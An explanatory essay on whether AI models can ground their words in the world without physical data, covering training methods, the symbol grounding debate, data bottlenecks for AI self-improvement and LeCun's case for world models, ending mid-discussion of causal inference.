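# Grounding AI models in the physical world, and whether a lack of physical data limits self-improvement

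## What grounding means and where AI training data comes from

In artificial intelligence and cognitive science, grounding is what connects a system's symbols or internal states to the things in the world they refer to. Most people connect the word "apple" to apples they have seen, held and eaten. A large language model, the kind of neural network behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, instead learns mostly from text, along with images, sound and practice on computer tasks. Some philosophers and AI researchers think such a model lacks contact with the world its words describe, and that only sensing and acting can provide it. Others think text provides enough contact because it is written by people who live in the world.

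A second dispute is about whether AI systems that do AI research could keep building better successors inside data centres, or whether improvement would stall for lack of data that only the physical world can provide. People often apply conclusions from the dispute about meaning to this one about self-improvement, partly because the word "grounding" appears in both. Keeping them separate requires some understanding of what the training data are and how a network learns from them.

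### Learning from text and images

A language model works on tokens, which are whole words, pieces of words such as "-ing", and punctuation marks. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (Coelho Mollo and Millière, 2023) outlines how such a model is trained. Given "She picked an apple from the", the network converts each token into a vector (a long list of numbers) and uses the vectors to compute a probability for every token that could come next. It might give "tree" 0.4 and "bowl" 0.3, with the remainder spread over thousands of other tokens. The training procedure computes a penalty, usually the negative logarithm of the probability the network gave to the token that actually came next. If that token was "tree", the penalty is −ln 0.4, or about 0.92. The procedure then slightly adjusts the network's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, to make "tree" more probable in that context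 and the alternatives less probable. If "tree" had started at 0.9, the penalty would have been about 0.11 and the adjustment smaller.

The text already contains the answers the model learns to predict, so nobody has to label it, and much of the written internet can serve as training data. In a public summary under the EU's AI Act, OpenAI reports training its model GPT-6 Astra on more than 10 trillion text tokens, the highest band on the form, from a mixture of public, partner, synthetic (produced by AI systems or simulators) and human-generated material. Learning to predict text also gives words that appear in similar contexts similar vectors, so the vector for "apple" is close to the one for "pear".

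Developers can turn images into tokens for the same network. *Apertus 1.5* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) gives the recipe for an open model from a group of Swiss research institutions. The model uses a tokenizer, a separate network that maps each block of 16 by 16 pixels to one of 131,072 codes. A 512 by 512 pixel photograph of an apple becomes a grid of 32 by 32 codes, or 1,024 tokens, plus markers for the start of the image, the end of each row and the end of the image. The codes join the text tokens in the model's vocabulary. Early in training, the network learns to predict the next image code from the codes before it, just as it predicts the next text token. Developers convert sound into tokens in much the same way, at 40 tokens a second.

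The tokenizer was trained only to reconstruct pixels, so nothing about the code for a patch of red skin marks it as fruit. Apertus learns that link later, from images paired with text, by predicting only the text. Some of those captions come from other AI models, and Xu and colleagues warn that they can contain factual errors. The codes also lose detail. An earlier tokenizer from the same family, which uses blocks of 8 by 8 pixels and needs four times as many tokens per image, reproduces pictures more faithfully. The difference is largest for charts, medical images and documents. *Studying Image Tokenizers as Visual Languages in Unified Multimodal Models* (2026) notes that the choice of tokenizer may even affect how well a model handles text. Other designs skip discrete codes and feed the network continuous numbers from the image. In every case, the picture reaches the network as vectors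 in the same sequence as the words.

### Data from practice

A network trained on text and photographs learns only from what someone has already recorded. In reinforcement learning, a system also generates data by trying things, and training adjusts it towards what scores well. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical book on the method, starts from the observation that for many tasks nobody can easily demonstrate the right steps, but a program called a verifier can check the final answer.

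Suppose a model gets a request for a program that sorts a list, and generates sixteen candidates. The verifier runs each candidate on some test lists, and three return the right order. Training then raises the probability of the steps that led to those three. Each attempt, together with its score, is a piece of training data that no person wrote. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the quantity to minimise, which in slightly simplified notation is

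$$L(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\text{verify}(y, y^*)\right] + \beta\, D_{KL}\left(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{ref}\right)$$

Here θ is the network's parameters, y is the model's answer, y* is the reference answer, and verify(y, y*) is the score, which the formula averages over many questions and attempts. The second term measures how far the model's probabilities have drifted from those of a reference model, typically a copy from before this stage of training, and β sets how strongly the formula penalizes that drift. Without this penalty, training could severely damage the model's general language ability while improving its score only slightly.

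A verifier can be wrong. *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards* (2026) points out that passing the public tests is necessary but not sufficient for a program to be correct. A sorting program might handle every list in the test set but fail on a list with repeated numbers, and reinforcement learning would still reward it. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also counts as verifiers learned judges, which are networks that score things like the quality of an explanation. They extend the method to tasks that have no exact check, but they can also make mistakes.

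*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* lists mathematics, code, formal logic, factual questions with a database to consult, and games as checkable domains. A computer can run all of those checks by itself, thousands at a time. Checking whether a robot gripper has bruised an apple is harder because it takes a camera, a pressure sensor, or a simulator that models bruising accurately. A real arm can also make attempts only as fast as it can move.

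### Five kinds of grounding

Researchers use "grounding" for several different connections. Coelho Mollo and Millière distinguish five, and one word is enough to illustrate them all:

- Sensorimotor grounding links "apple" to perceiving apples and acting on them: the look of the skin, the grip, the bite.
- Communicative grounding is the work two speakers do to settle that by "apple" they both mean the fruit and not the computer company.
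- Epistemic grounding links "apple" to entries in a store of facts, such as a database that lists varieties and harvest dates.
- Relational grounding links "apple" to other words, such as "fruit", "pear" and "orchard".
- Referential grounding links "apple" to actual apples.

Next-token training supplies a good deal of relational grounding, since it relates words to the words they appear with. The dispute is over referential grounding. Coelho Mollo and Millière hold that only this kind connects representations to the world, because the other four connect them to each other, and that language models can have it without senses or a body. The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad, who posed the original "symbol grounding problem" in 1990, disagrees that they can. In *Vector Grounding?* (2023), he says that the word "apples" is directly grounded for him if he can recognise and manipulate apples in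 the world. On his view, some words must get their reference through sensorimotor capacity before language can ground the rest. People who disagree about whether a chatbot is "grounded" may therefore mean different kinds of grounding.

A system is embodied if it has a body, real or simulated, through which it senses and acts. Having a body does not settle what the system's words are about. In a later blog post on their paper, Coelho Mollo and Millière give the example of a language model that translates spoken requests into commands for a robot's separate controller. They argue that the model's words gain no new reference merely because another part of the machine moves. They are more interested in vision-language-action models, networks that take camera images and an instruction and output robot movements. Training these models favours at least some internal states because they help the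 robot's actions succeed.

A system could also have rich sensory data without a body. Coelho Mollo and Millière imagine an implant that records everything a person perceives and does from birth, and a network that learns to predict the next few seconds of such recordings from millions of people. Its representation of "apple" would be richly linked to sight, touch and taste, but the network would never have picked up an apple itself. Harnad requires a robot that can act on its own, but leaves open how many senses it would need and what kind of body.

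### Three ways to run short of data

"Lack of physical data" is also ambiguous. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) distinguishes three kinds of shortage, a breakdown it credits to Herbie Bradley. In a shortage of quantity, the developer has the right sort of data but needs more of it, such as more articles like those on Wikipedia. In a shortage of quality, the data teach the right skill at too low a standard. For example, a model that has learned mathematics from mediocre worked answers may need experts' step-by-step solutions to difficult problems. In a shortage of coverage, the skill or knowledge is missing from the data altogether. Forethought's example is how to operate the machines in a factory.

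Training data can have poor coverage even when there is a lot of it. Forethought notes that a training set may contain many finished financial models in Excel but no record of the steps an analyst takes to build one. This problem is probably worse for physical skills. The internet is full of apple pie recipes, but hardly anyone has written down how hard to press the peeler from one moment to the next, and more recipes would not add that information. Complaints about missing physical data are therefore mostly about coverage, although quantity also becomes a problem once people start recording robots, because they have so few hours of recordings.

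How serious a data shortage is also depends on the learner's sample efficiency. A more sample-efficient learner needs less data to reach a given level of skill, and today's networks are much less sample-efficient than people. A few hours of practice might be enough for an apprentice but teach a current network almost nothing. This matters for self-improvement because AI systems that do research might find more efficient ways to learn.

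### Self-improvement, and three separate questions

Recursive self-improvement means AI systems improving AI systems, with each generation better at making the next. It doesn't have to be fast. If the first generation takes twelve months to produce its successor, the second takes nine, and the third takes just under seven, progress is accelerating. But if each advance is harder to find than the last, the intervals might instead be twelve, fifteen and almost nineteen months. The improvement would still be recursive, but it would be slowing down.

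A software intelligence explosion is accelerating AI self-improvement that comes from better algorithms and data, with little growth in computing hardware. Forethought places its start roughly at the point where an AI company would make as much research progress with only its AI systems as with only its human researchers. Skill at AI research would grow explosively first. Skill at other work, such as nursing or construction, might lag well behind until AI systems had learned from data specific to those jobs. Forethought concludes that data shortages would slow such an explosion without stopping it, but many sceptics dispute this.

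Three questions run through all of this:

1. Do a model's words refer to anything, or do they have meaning only for the people who read them?
2. Can a model predict what will happen in the physical world, and act in it successfully?
3. Does missing physical data put a ceiling on how far AI systems can improve themselves?

They are easy to confuse, but a board game shows how they differ. Researchers who examined networks trained only on written records of moves found that these networks encode the board position internally, and that the encoding affects which moves they produce. Coelho Mollo and Millière suggest, tentatively, that in such a case text prediction alone may be enough for internal states to be about something beyond text. Even if they are right, the network still cannot pick up a piece or predict whether one will topple when bumped, because the move records contain no information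 about either. This lack of physical knowledge doesn't limit how well it can play. The rules of the game can act as the verifier, so a program can generate its own games and learn from who won, as the AI company DeepMind's AlphaZero did in both chess and Go.

By contrast, an orchard robot that picks apples without bruising them would clearly succeed at acting in the physical world. Philosophers could still dispute whether its internal label for apples refers to apples, and its skill would not be evidence either way on whether AI research needs data from orchards. That depends on how much of AI research resembles the board game, with results that a computer can check by itself, and how much has to wait for results from a chip factory or a laboratory.

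## Can words mean anything to a system that has only read them?

The symbol grounding problem is the question of how symbols inside a computer could mean something to the system itself, and not only to the people who read its output. Harnad's 1990 version was about programs that manipulated symbols by explicit rules. He asked readers to imagine someone trying to learn Chinese as a first language from a Chinese-Chinese dictionary. Every definition consists of more characters the learner doesn't understand, so looking them up never connects any of them to the things they refer to.

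Language models compute with vectors that reflect how people use words, so the vectors are less arbitrary than the characters in the dictionary. Coelho Mollo and Millière think the puzzle remains, because a model that has only read text seems to relate vectors only to other vectors. They call this version the vector grounding problem.

### The case that text is not enough

Harnad's own solution to the dictionary problem starts with the senses. A system would first form "iconic" representations, which preserve the shape an object projects onto the system's sensors, such as the round patch an apple makes on a camera chip. From many of these it would form "categorical" representations, which keep only the features that stay constant across apples and distinguish them from other things, such as tomatoes. The word "apple" then names the category. Once a learner has enough of these words, it can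 learn new ones from definitions. Someone who can already pick out apples, green things and narrow things can learn "pear" from a sentence. Harnad expected neural networks to learn the sensory categories and symbolic programs to combine their names.

A system may need to ground relatively few words directly before it can learn the rest from definitions. In *Category Learning, Turing Testing, LLMs & Symbol Grounding*, Harnad cites research on dictionaries suggesting that as few as 1,000 content words could define all the others, and that these are among the words children learn earliest. But he holds that a learner must acquire the categories behind those words by trial and error, finding out from the consequences whether it did the right thing with the right kind of thing. A child who bites into a crab apple gets that sort of correction, while a text-only model does not. On Harnad's account,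 the model has therefore not grounded even one of the thousand words, so definitions cannot supply the rest.

Emily Bender and Alexander Koller, two computational linguists, made a different argument in 2020. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2024) explains that Bender and Koller separate the form of language, which is what appears in the training text, from its meaning. They define meaning as the relation between an expression and what somebody intends to communicate by using it. A system that learns only from form therefore has access to the expressions but not to what people intend to communicate with them.

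Bender and Koller's best-known illustration involves two English speakers stranded on neighbouring islands, who send each other messages through an underwater telegraph cable. A superintelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and has never perceived a coconut or a tree, but it learns which signals tend to follow which. Then it cuts the cable and answers the messages itself, using the patterns it has learned. The signal for "coconut" turns up in its replies wherever a castaway would expect it. Bender and Koller argue that the octopus means nothing by the signal, and that whatever meaning the replies seem to have comes from the castaways who read them.

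### What a learner can get from assertions

Bender and Koller also asked whether a system could work out what a programming language does just by reading code, without running any. This case is easier to reason about because success is clearly defined as being able to do what a compiler does. Critics answered that code contains tests. A programmer who writes "x = 3; assert x == 3" expects the check to pass, so the line carries some information about what "=" does. In *Provable Limitations of Acquiring Meaning from Ungrounded Form*, Merrill, Goldberg and colleagues (2021) worked out mathematically how much a learner could infer about meaning from such assertions.

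They gave the learner more help than any real text would. It can put questions to an oracle, a perfect source of answers about whether two expressions have the same value in a given context:

$$\aleph_L(e, e' \mid \kappa) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } [\![e \mid \kappa]\!]_L = [\![e' \mid \kappa]\!]_L \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Here e and e′ are expressions in the language L, κ is the surrounding text, and the double brackets stand for the value of the expression in that context. The learner can make any finite number of queries to the oracle about an expression before producing a representation of it. A separate procedure, without access to the oracle, must then decide from two of these representations whether the expressions have the same value in a given context. If it is always right, for every language in some class, Merrill and colleagues say that the learner can emulate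 the meanings in that class.

They prove that this is possible when every expression has the same value wherever it can validly appear, a property they call strong transparency. Sums of whole numbers are an example, because 2+6 is 8 in any longer sum. The learner goes through possible strings in a fixed order, queries the oracle about whether each equals the target, and records the position of the first match. Suppose the list begins 0, 1, 2, 3, 4. For "2+2", the first match is "4", in fifth place, so the learner records 5, as it does for "1+3" and "4". Two expressions get the same number exactly when they have the same value.

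Harnad would probably be unimpressed, because the number 5 records that three expressions have the same value but doesn't connect them to four of anything. Merrill and colleagues count a system as understanding if its representations preserve relations such as sameness of value. Someone with only the Chinese dictionary might meet that standard too, given enough time. So even their positive result doesn't help solve the symbol grounding problem.

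The negative result concerns languages in which one expression can take different values in different contexts, as variables do in Python and pronouns do in English. Merrill and colleagues build a family of small languages based on Python, each containing a function that checks whether a number n is less than a constant M. M is fixed within each language, may be infinite, and is unknown to the learner. Suppose the learner asks whether the function's output equals True when n is ten, a thousand and a million, and the oracle answers yes each time. The learner has to stop asking at some point, and if it stops here, the answers fit both a language where M is infinite and one where M is 1,000,001. It therefore produces the same representation for both languages, even though their functions give different outputs when n is two million. Asking about larger numbers before stopping doesn't help, because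 a still larger finite M would also fit the answers.

This shows that facts about which expressions agree can leave meaning undetermined, even with a perfect oracle and unlimited time. Someone who could look at the value of M could determine the meaning easily, which illustrates what contact with the thing itself might add. But the theorem requires exact success in every context and for every language in the family. A person with only the oracle's answers would also fail. And a learner that is right for every n up to a million might be good enough for most purposes.

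Ordinary language is even further from this framework, in which the value of an expression depends only on the surrounding text. "The dog" would have to refer to the same thing whichever dog is in the room. Merrill and colleagues make no strong claim about natural language, though they expect its added complexity to make understanding harder, if anything. I don't think we can infer much from the theorem about whether a model could learn what "apple" means, but it does show that assertions in text need not be sufficient.

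### The case that text can be enough

The critics' point about tests applies outside programming too. People mostly try to say true things, so their sentences reflect the world they live in. One way to build on this is to deny that meaning depends on reference. Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill argued in 2022 that a word's meaning comes largely from its conceptual role, the way its concept relates to other concepts. Part of knowing what "larger" means is knowing that if an apple is larger than a plum, and the plum is larger than a cherry, then the apple is larger than the cherry. On this view, a network that had learned enough such relations would have much of the word's meaning, even if it had never encountered the objects being compared.

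The view is most convincing for words like "and", which don't name anything. Coelho Mollo and Millière accept that a model's grasp of such words might be as meaningful as it could be, but they don't think this is true of "apple". A novelist could invent a fruit and describe all its relations to trees, pies and orchards, but those relations alone would not make the fruit exist. Defenders of conceptual role can reply that "meaning" was never supposed to cover the link to actual fruit, but that reply leaves Harnad's question unanswered.

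Coelho Mollo and Millière try to answer it directly. In the peer-reviewed version of their paper, which appeared in February 2026, they set two conditions for an internal state to refer to something in the world:

- The causal condition: the state carries information about the thing, as smoke carries information about fire.
- The selection condition: evolution, learning or training has preserved the state because it carries that information, which gives it the function of doing so.

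The selection condition makes error possible. Smoke can't misrepresent fire, because it wasn't selected to indicate fire. But some neurons in the visual cortex have the function of detecting edges, because detecting edges helped animals survive, and they misrepresent the scene when an optical illusion activates them with no edge present. Coelho Mollo and Millière take both conditions from mainstream theories of how brains represent things.

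A text-only model can meet the causal condition for "apple" because growers and cooks handled apples and wrote about them, and training on their text shaped the model's internal states. This link is indirect, but people often rely on such links too. Most people have never been near enriched uranium, but their term "enriched uranium" still refers to it.

The selection condition is harder to meet. In next-token training, success depends only on predicting the next piece of text, not on how apples behave. Coelho Mollo and Millière base their main argument on a later stage, when developers tune a model on people's preferences between answers. Suppose judges see two answers about whether apples float and prefer the accurate one. Training makes answers like it more probable and reinforces the internal states that helped produce it. It reinforces those states because they carry information about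 apples, so success now depends on how apples actually behave. A model can meet this standard imperfectly and still refer to apples, because its output can be wrong about apples only if its states were about apples.

They argue more tentatively that next-token training can sometimes be enough by itself. There are far more ways to describe a situation than there are situations, so a network may predict text more efficiently by keeping track of the situation than by memorising descriptions. The clearest evidence comes from the board-game networks. When researchers altered the internal state of one trained on Othello so that it represented one of the opponent's pieces as its own, its predicted moves changed to fit the altered board. Othello has fixed rules and very few kinds of thing to keep track of, and Coelho Mollo and Millière expect the same effect in ordinary text only in limited domains.

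The philosopher Jumbly Grindrod finds it odd that a fairly marginal stage of training should decide whether a model's words are about anything, since models are already impressive before that stage. Coelho Mollo and Millière reply that being impressive and having meaning are separate, since quite simple organisms have internal states that represent things.

*Do LLMs Really Represent the World?* raises a more damaging objection. It accepts the general theory but disputes how it applies, arguing that a model's states represent statistics about which words occur together, and that tuning then redirects them towards what people believe. If the people judging the model's answers all share a false belief about apples, training will reward the false answer. Coelho Mollo and Millière could respond that the judges' beliefs usually track apples, much as edge detectors usually track edges. They could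 also point to training with a verifier, where a program either sorts the list or doesn't, whatever anyone believes. But the verifier example does more to show that "list" can have meaning for a model than that "apple" can.

### Why cameras and bodies don't settle it

If a text-only model can meet both conditions, it doesn't need a camera or a body to refer to apples. Coelho Mollo and Millière add that having either would not guarantee reference. A camera gives the system another representation, a vector computed from pixels, but linking the word "apple" to that vector doesn't explain what makes the vector about apples. Harnad's iconic representations resemble the objects they come from, but somebody still needs to explain why that resemblance amounts to reference.

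Coelho Mollo and Millière's main example is CLIP, a network trained on pictures and captions. Training rewarded it for giving matching pairs similar vectors and mismatched pairs different ones. The pictures carry information about the world, so CLIP meets the causal condition. But it was rewarded only for matching image files with text files, and Coelho Mollo and Millière doubt that this gave any of its states the function of tracking apples. Other systems attach an image encoder to a trained language model whose parameters stay frozen. The language model keeps whatever reference it already had, and the images add none.

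By the same reasoning, a robot body adds nothing when the language model only passes instructions to a separate controller, because nothing that happens to the robot changes the model. In a vision-language-action model, the apple's behaviour helps determine which internal states survive training, and Coelho Mollo and Millière think this could strengthen reference.

This brings them closer to Harnad than the slogan about cameras and bodies suggests, because his learner also acquires categories by making mistakes and being corrected. The remaining disagreement is that Harnad requires the correction to come from the thing itself, through the learner's own actions, while Coelho Mollo and Millière also allow it to come from other people's reports about the thing.

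### Inherited grounding

Floridi, Jia and Tohmé (2025), in *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models*, take a position between the two. They argue that language models get around the symbol grounding problem without solving it, by using text that people have already grounded.

They set this out by comparing two routes from a question to a claim about the world. A person can consult reliable text and interpret it. A person can also put the question to a model and interpret its output. If h stands for the person's situation, including what they already know and want to find out, the model's answer is sound when

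$$P_{AI}(h) \subseteq P_{human}(h)$$

Floridi and colleagues compare the claims a person would read into a model's output with the claims a suitably idealised person could draw from reliable sources. They call a claim a hallucination if it is in the first set but not the second, and they consider such failures intrinsic to the way language models work. For example, a model asked how to store apples hallucinates if its output includes a method that no reliable source supports.

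The formula does not include apples themselves. If every reliable source makes the same mistake about storing them, a model that repeats the mistake is sound but wrong. The framework links people directly to the world through experience, but it gives the model no such link. Floridi and colleagues therefore consider the model's apparent competence derivative.

Harnad agrees that the models lack grounding but thinks "circumvent" is too kind a word for what he calls cheating, with "a superhuman database of crib notes". He distinguishes the ordinary Turing test, in which a machine must converse as well as a person, from a robotic version in which it must also do what a person can do with the things it talks about. He thinks language models pass the first because they have access to nearly everything people have written, but that only passing the second would show grounding. He also finds the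 link from experience in Floridi and colleagues' framework too weak, because receiving impressions of apples and naming them is much less than being able to handle them.

Harnad accepts that an ungrounded model can teach. A definition works if the learner already understands the words in it, whether or not the source does. A chatbot can therefore explain what a quince is to somebody who knows apples and pears, even if "quince" means nothing to the chatbot.

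Both sides agree that people who had handled apples wrote the model's training text, and that the model has handled none. Coelho Mollo and Millière think reference passes to the model through a chain of testimony, as it does to a child who learns about uranium at school. Floridi and colleagues think the chain passes on useful information, but that only the people have grounding. It is hard to think of an experiment that would decide between them, because they don't disagree about what the model will do.

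### Grounding without a body

A system without a body need not be limited to text. In *Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment*, Ma and Narayanan (2026) argue that a system can ground its symbols by acting in a digital environment. They define embodiment as being present in physical space, and grounding as giving symbols consistent values that depend on something outside the symbols, even something digital.

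Their argument starts by defining intelligence as four capacities, and then asks what each one requires:

- Motivation needs grounding, because a system that only predicts symbols has no reason to rank one state of affairs above another.
- Prediction doesn't need it, as the fluency of language models shows.
- Understanding causes needs an environment with consistent rules, where the system can act and see what changes.
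- Learning from experience needs some outside standard of better and worse.

None of the four needs a physical body, so Ma and Narayanan conclude that intelligence doesn't either. They imagine a language model that works on the internet and has to make a certain amount of money by a deadline. It looks for work such as fixing code, writes small programs to sell, and compares what each activity earns. A human helper transfers money and gets past bot checks, but contributes no ideas. Changes in its earnings show the agent whether a plan worked.

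This is a good answer to the claim that only physical objects can give a system feedback on its actions, but how far it extends is less clear. Trial and error would ground the agent's use of "file", "password" and "payment", but by Harnad's standard "apple" would still be ungrounded because the agent has never handled one. A thousand words learned from digital life might not be enough to define the rest of the dictionary. The dictionary research Harnad cites suggests that the words needed for this are ones children learn early, which presumably include many words for food, animals and body parts.

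The conclusion also depends on the choice of four capacities. Ma and Narayanan grant that physical intuition may require a body, but argue that intelligence doesn't require physical intuition. Anyone who counts a feel for how objects move as part of intelligence will reject the argument. Ma and Narayanan also concede that artificial intelligence will probably arise first in embodied systems, because building a rich and consistent digital environment is so hard.

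### Does the octopus lack reference or knowledge?

The octopus story has been used to make two claims that are easy to confuse. Bender and Koller predicted that the octopus would eventually give itself away, for instance if a castaway asked how to build a coconut catapult. In Coelho Mollo and Millière's version, the castaways might never notice anything wrong, but the messages are still supposed to be meaningless.

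The catapult prediction is about knowledge. Current language models often give plausible answers to questions like this one, as Coelho Mollo and Millière point out. This doesn't quite refute the prediction, since the models have read a large part of the internet and the octopus has overheard only two people. But it suggests that the octopus failed because its data covered too little, and that more text would have helped. Experiments are needed to find out how much physical knowledge text can supply.

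Now suppose that a coconut floats past and the octopus doesn't recognise it. This failure is also a lack of knowledge, and it doesn't prove that the octopus's "coconut" signal never referred to anything. Most people wouldn't recognise enriched uranium if they saw it, but they can still talk about it.

The thought experiment would isolate reference only if the octopus answered every question perfectly and still meant nothing. In that case the story no longer provides evidence, and the verdict depends on what one already thinks reference requires. Bender and Koller think the octopus lacks an intention to communicate, while Harnad thinks it lacks what it would have learned by acting on coconuts. On Coelho Mollo and Millière's account, the octopus is causally linked to coconuts indirectly, through the castaways, but it probably fails the selection condition because it learned only to match signals.

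Their account also implies that the octopus's signals would start to be about coconuts if feedback taught it which signals led castaways to them. Suppose it tells a castaway where to find coconuts, but the castaway finds none and sends back an angry message. The octopus adjusts, and over many such exchanges it keeps the patterns that lead castaways to coconuts, although it never leaves the water. A chatbot tuned for accuracy is more like this octopus, while a model that has only learned to predict text is more like the original one. The original story shows that a system can lack knowledge of things it has only read about, but not that it can't refer to them.

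### What each side would have to concede

Harnad concedes that a model without any grounding could hold a conversation as well as a person. If so, its lack of grounding is no reason to expect it to fail at tasks that consist of words, and anyone who predicts such a failure needs separate evidence. Harnad also needs to explain why someone with a thousand directly grounded words can learn from testimony what other words refer to, but a system with none cannot. His answer is that definitions need a foundation of grounded words. That is plausible for a learner who starts with a dictionary, but less obviously right for one that has learned the connections among nearly all the words people have written.

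Bender and Koller would have to stop using the catapult as an example of something text can't teach. This doesn't affect their definition of meaning, because Coelho Mollo and Millière set aside whether a model intends to communicate anything.

Coelho Mollo and Millière defend a correspondingly thin kind of meaning. An edge detector in the brain has meaning in their sense, though nobody supposes that it understands edges. Their account also depends on a system's history. If an untrained network happened by chance to have exactly the same parameters as a tuned chatbot, it would produce the same answers, but on their account none of its states would refer to anything until further training gave them a function. They accept this strange consequence. In a later post, they also acknowledge that a model's complete dependence on human intermediaries is a substantial difference from the biological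 case, and that its internal states may divide up the world in ways that don't match human concepts. For example, a state that responds to the word "apple" might track something useful for prediction that no human language has a word for.

Showing that a language model's words refer to real things would not answer the AI researcher Yann LeCun's complaint that these models are poor at predicting what will happen in the physical world. A person can use the word "uranium" to refer to uranium without knowing how to enrich it.

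## The case for learning from sensing and acting

LeCun's complaint is practical and doesn't depend on any theory of meaning. Someone can accept that a chatbot's word "apple" refers to apples and still doubt that the chatbot could pick one without breaking the branch. People who make this case think a system must learn how the world responds to its actions, and that text teaches too little of this. LeCun wants models that learn from video and other sensor data, while the reinforcement learning researchers David Silver and Richard Sutton want systems that learn from the results of their actions. The roboticist Rodney Brooks thinks robots mainly lack data about touch.

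### Predicting what an action will do

LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks and has since left Meta to co-found AMI Labs, which builds what he thinks should replace language models. Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026) quotes him as saying that almost none of today's agentic systems, which take actions as well as answer questions, can predict what their actions will do.

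He thinks they need a world model. In a published conversation, LeCun and Manyika (2026), in *Learning Abstractions*, he defines this as something that takes the state of the world and an action the system imagines taking, and predicts the state that would result:

$$\hat{s}_{t+1} = f(s_t, a_t)$$

Here s is the state, a is the action and t is the time. A system with a good f can plan. Suppose an orchard robot has to get an apple into its basket. If it pulls the apple straight down, f predicts a bent branch and two fallen apples. If it twists the apple, f predicts a clean break at the stem. The robot therefore twists, although it has never tried either movement on that tree.

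LeCun distinguishes a world model from a model that doesn't take actions as input and so predicts only how things will go on by themselves. Others use the term more loosely. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes that it also covers video generators and learned simulators. The computer scientist Fei-Fei Li calls it one of the "most overloaded terms in AI today" in ABC News' *All the world's a robot-staging ground for tech entrepreneurs building 'physical AI'* (2026). A model that only continues videos can therefore be marketed as a world model without meeting LeCun's definition.

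Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, says in Brodsky's *Tech leaders eye world models as link to smarter AI* that AI has used world models since the 1950s. He adds that simple ones make planning hopeless, because nobody could plan a holiday as a sequence of 800 million muscle activations. LeCun agrees that a useful model needs several levels of detail. His contribution is a proposal for learning such a model from sensor data by predicting a simplified summary of the next moment instead of every pixel.

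LeCun uses driving to show how far current systems have to go. In The Korea Times' *AI pioneer sees Korea's role in developing world model*, he says that a teenager can learn to drive with a few hours of practice, while no company has a car that can drive itself everywhere. He thinks the teenager's advantage began in infancy.

### A four-year-old's data

LeCun makes the point with a calculation, which IT之家 reports in *杨立昆：仅靠文本训练 AI 永远无法达到人类水平智能*, a Chinese news article about an interview with him. By the age of four, a child has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and the optic nerves carry about 2 megabytes a second to the brain. A typical large language model trains on about 20 trillion tokens of about three bytes each.

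$$\text{Child: } 16{,}000 \times 3{,}600 \times 2 \times 10^{6} \approx 1.15 \times 10^{14} \text{ bytes}$$

$$\text{Text: } 20 \times 10^{12} \times 3 = 6 \times 10^{13} \text{ bytes}$$

LeCun rounds both figures to 10<sup>14</sup>. He repeated the comparison in Paris in July 2026, saying that a four-year-old "has seen as much training data as the biggest LLMs" (French Tech Journal, *LeCun at RAISE*, 2026). Since the text used to train LLMs is nearly everything public on the internet, he concludes that training on text alone will never produce human-level intelligence.

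The numbers are less certain than they look. Business Today's *‘Humans get a lot smarter than that’* records a 2023 version in which LeCun assumed that the eyes take in ten times as much data per second. In that version, a two-year-old had taken in 30 times as much data as the language models. In the current version, even a four-year-old has taken in only about twice as much, because LeCun has lowered the rate and the models now train on more text.

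A more basic problem is that bytes don't measure information. By LeCun's figures, a baby who looks at the ceiling for an hour takes in 7.2 billion bytes, equivalent to 2.4 billion tokens of text, but learns almost nothing. Most of what the eyes send in one second repeats what they sent the second before.

LeCun replies that repetition helps. A network that learns by prediction needs data in which one part gives clues to another, and video is full of such clues. For example, an apple that rolls behind a bowl usually comes out on the other side. Pure noise has no repetition, and nobody can learn anything from it. This is a good reason to think a network could learn a lot from video. But it also means that the amount a learner could get from a source depends on how much structure the source contains, which LeCun's calculation doesn't estimate for either the child's data or the text.

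People born blind create a further difficulty. In a LessWrong forum discussion about the views of the researcher Steven Byrnes and others on how efficiently brains learn, one commenter guessed that vision supplies more than 99% of the brain's sensory data, and vision and hearing together more than 99.5%. The commenter admitted that such figures are controversial. Yet people who are blind or deafblind from birth are about as capable as anyone else, except at tasks that need the missing sense. If the guess is right, a blind four-year-old has received at most about 1.2 × 10<sup>12</sup> bytes, roughly a fiftieth of the text in LeCun's comparison, and a deafblind child about half that.

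LeCun's reply, quoted by Brodsky, is that "for blind children, it's touch". Touch supplies far too few bytes to support his calculation, but the reply suggests a better argument. A blind child learns the shape of a cup by moving a hand around it, and learns about water by tipping the cup over. Blind and deafblind children do without most of the data LeCun counts, but they still act on things and notice what happens. Their success shows that the volume of visual data can't be what makes people intelligent. It doesn't show that acting is enough, because these children also learn a great deal from other people's language, as studies of blind adults' knowledge confirm.

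### What acting adds to watching

A learner with unlimited recordings can still be unable to tell what causes what. Suppose a room has a red lamp and a green lamp, and somebody has noted every minute for a year whether each was on. Each lamp was on half the time, and the two matched 90% of the time:

| | Green on | Green off |
|---|---|---|
| Red on | 45% | 5% |
| Red off | 5% | 45% |

At least two ways of wiring a room would produce this record. In one, a timer switches the red lamp on and off at random, and a faulty sensor beside it makes the green lamp copy it nine times out of ten. In the other, the timer controls the green lamp and the red lamp does the copying. Both produce the same percentages, so no amount of further note-taking would distinguish them.

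Now someone walks in and switches the red lamp on by hand. If red controls green, green will come on with probability 0.9. If green controls red, the green lamp carries on following its timer, and the probability that it is on stays at 0.5. Statisticians write "do" for an action that sets a variable from outside:

$$P(\text{green on} \mid \text{red on}) = 0.9 \text{ in both rooms}$$

$$P(\text{green on} \mid do(\text{red on})) = \begin{cases} 0.9 & \text{if red controls green} \\ 0.5 & \text{if green controls red} \end{cases}$$

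A few tries are usually enough. Each time the green lamp comes on, the odds that red controls it go up by a factor of 0.9/0.5, or 1.8. If the two wirings seemed equally likely at first, and green then comes on five times out of five, the odds are about 19 to 1.

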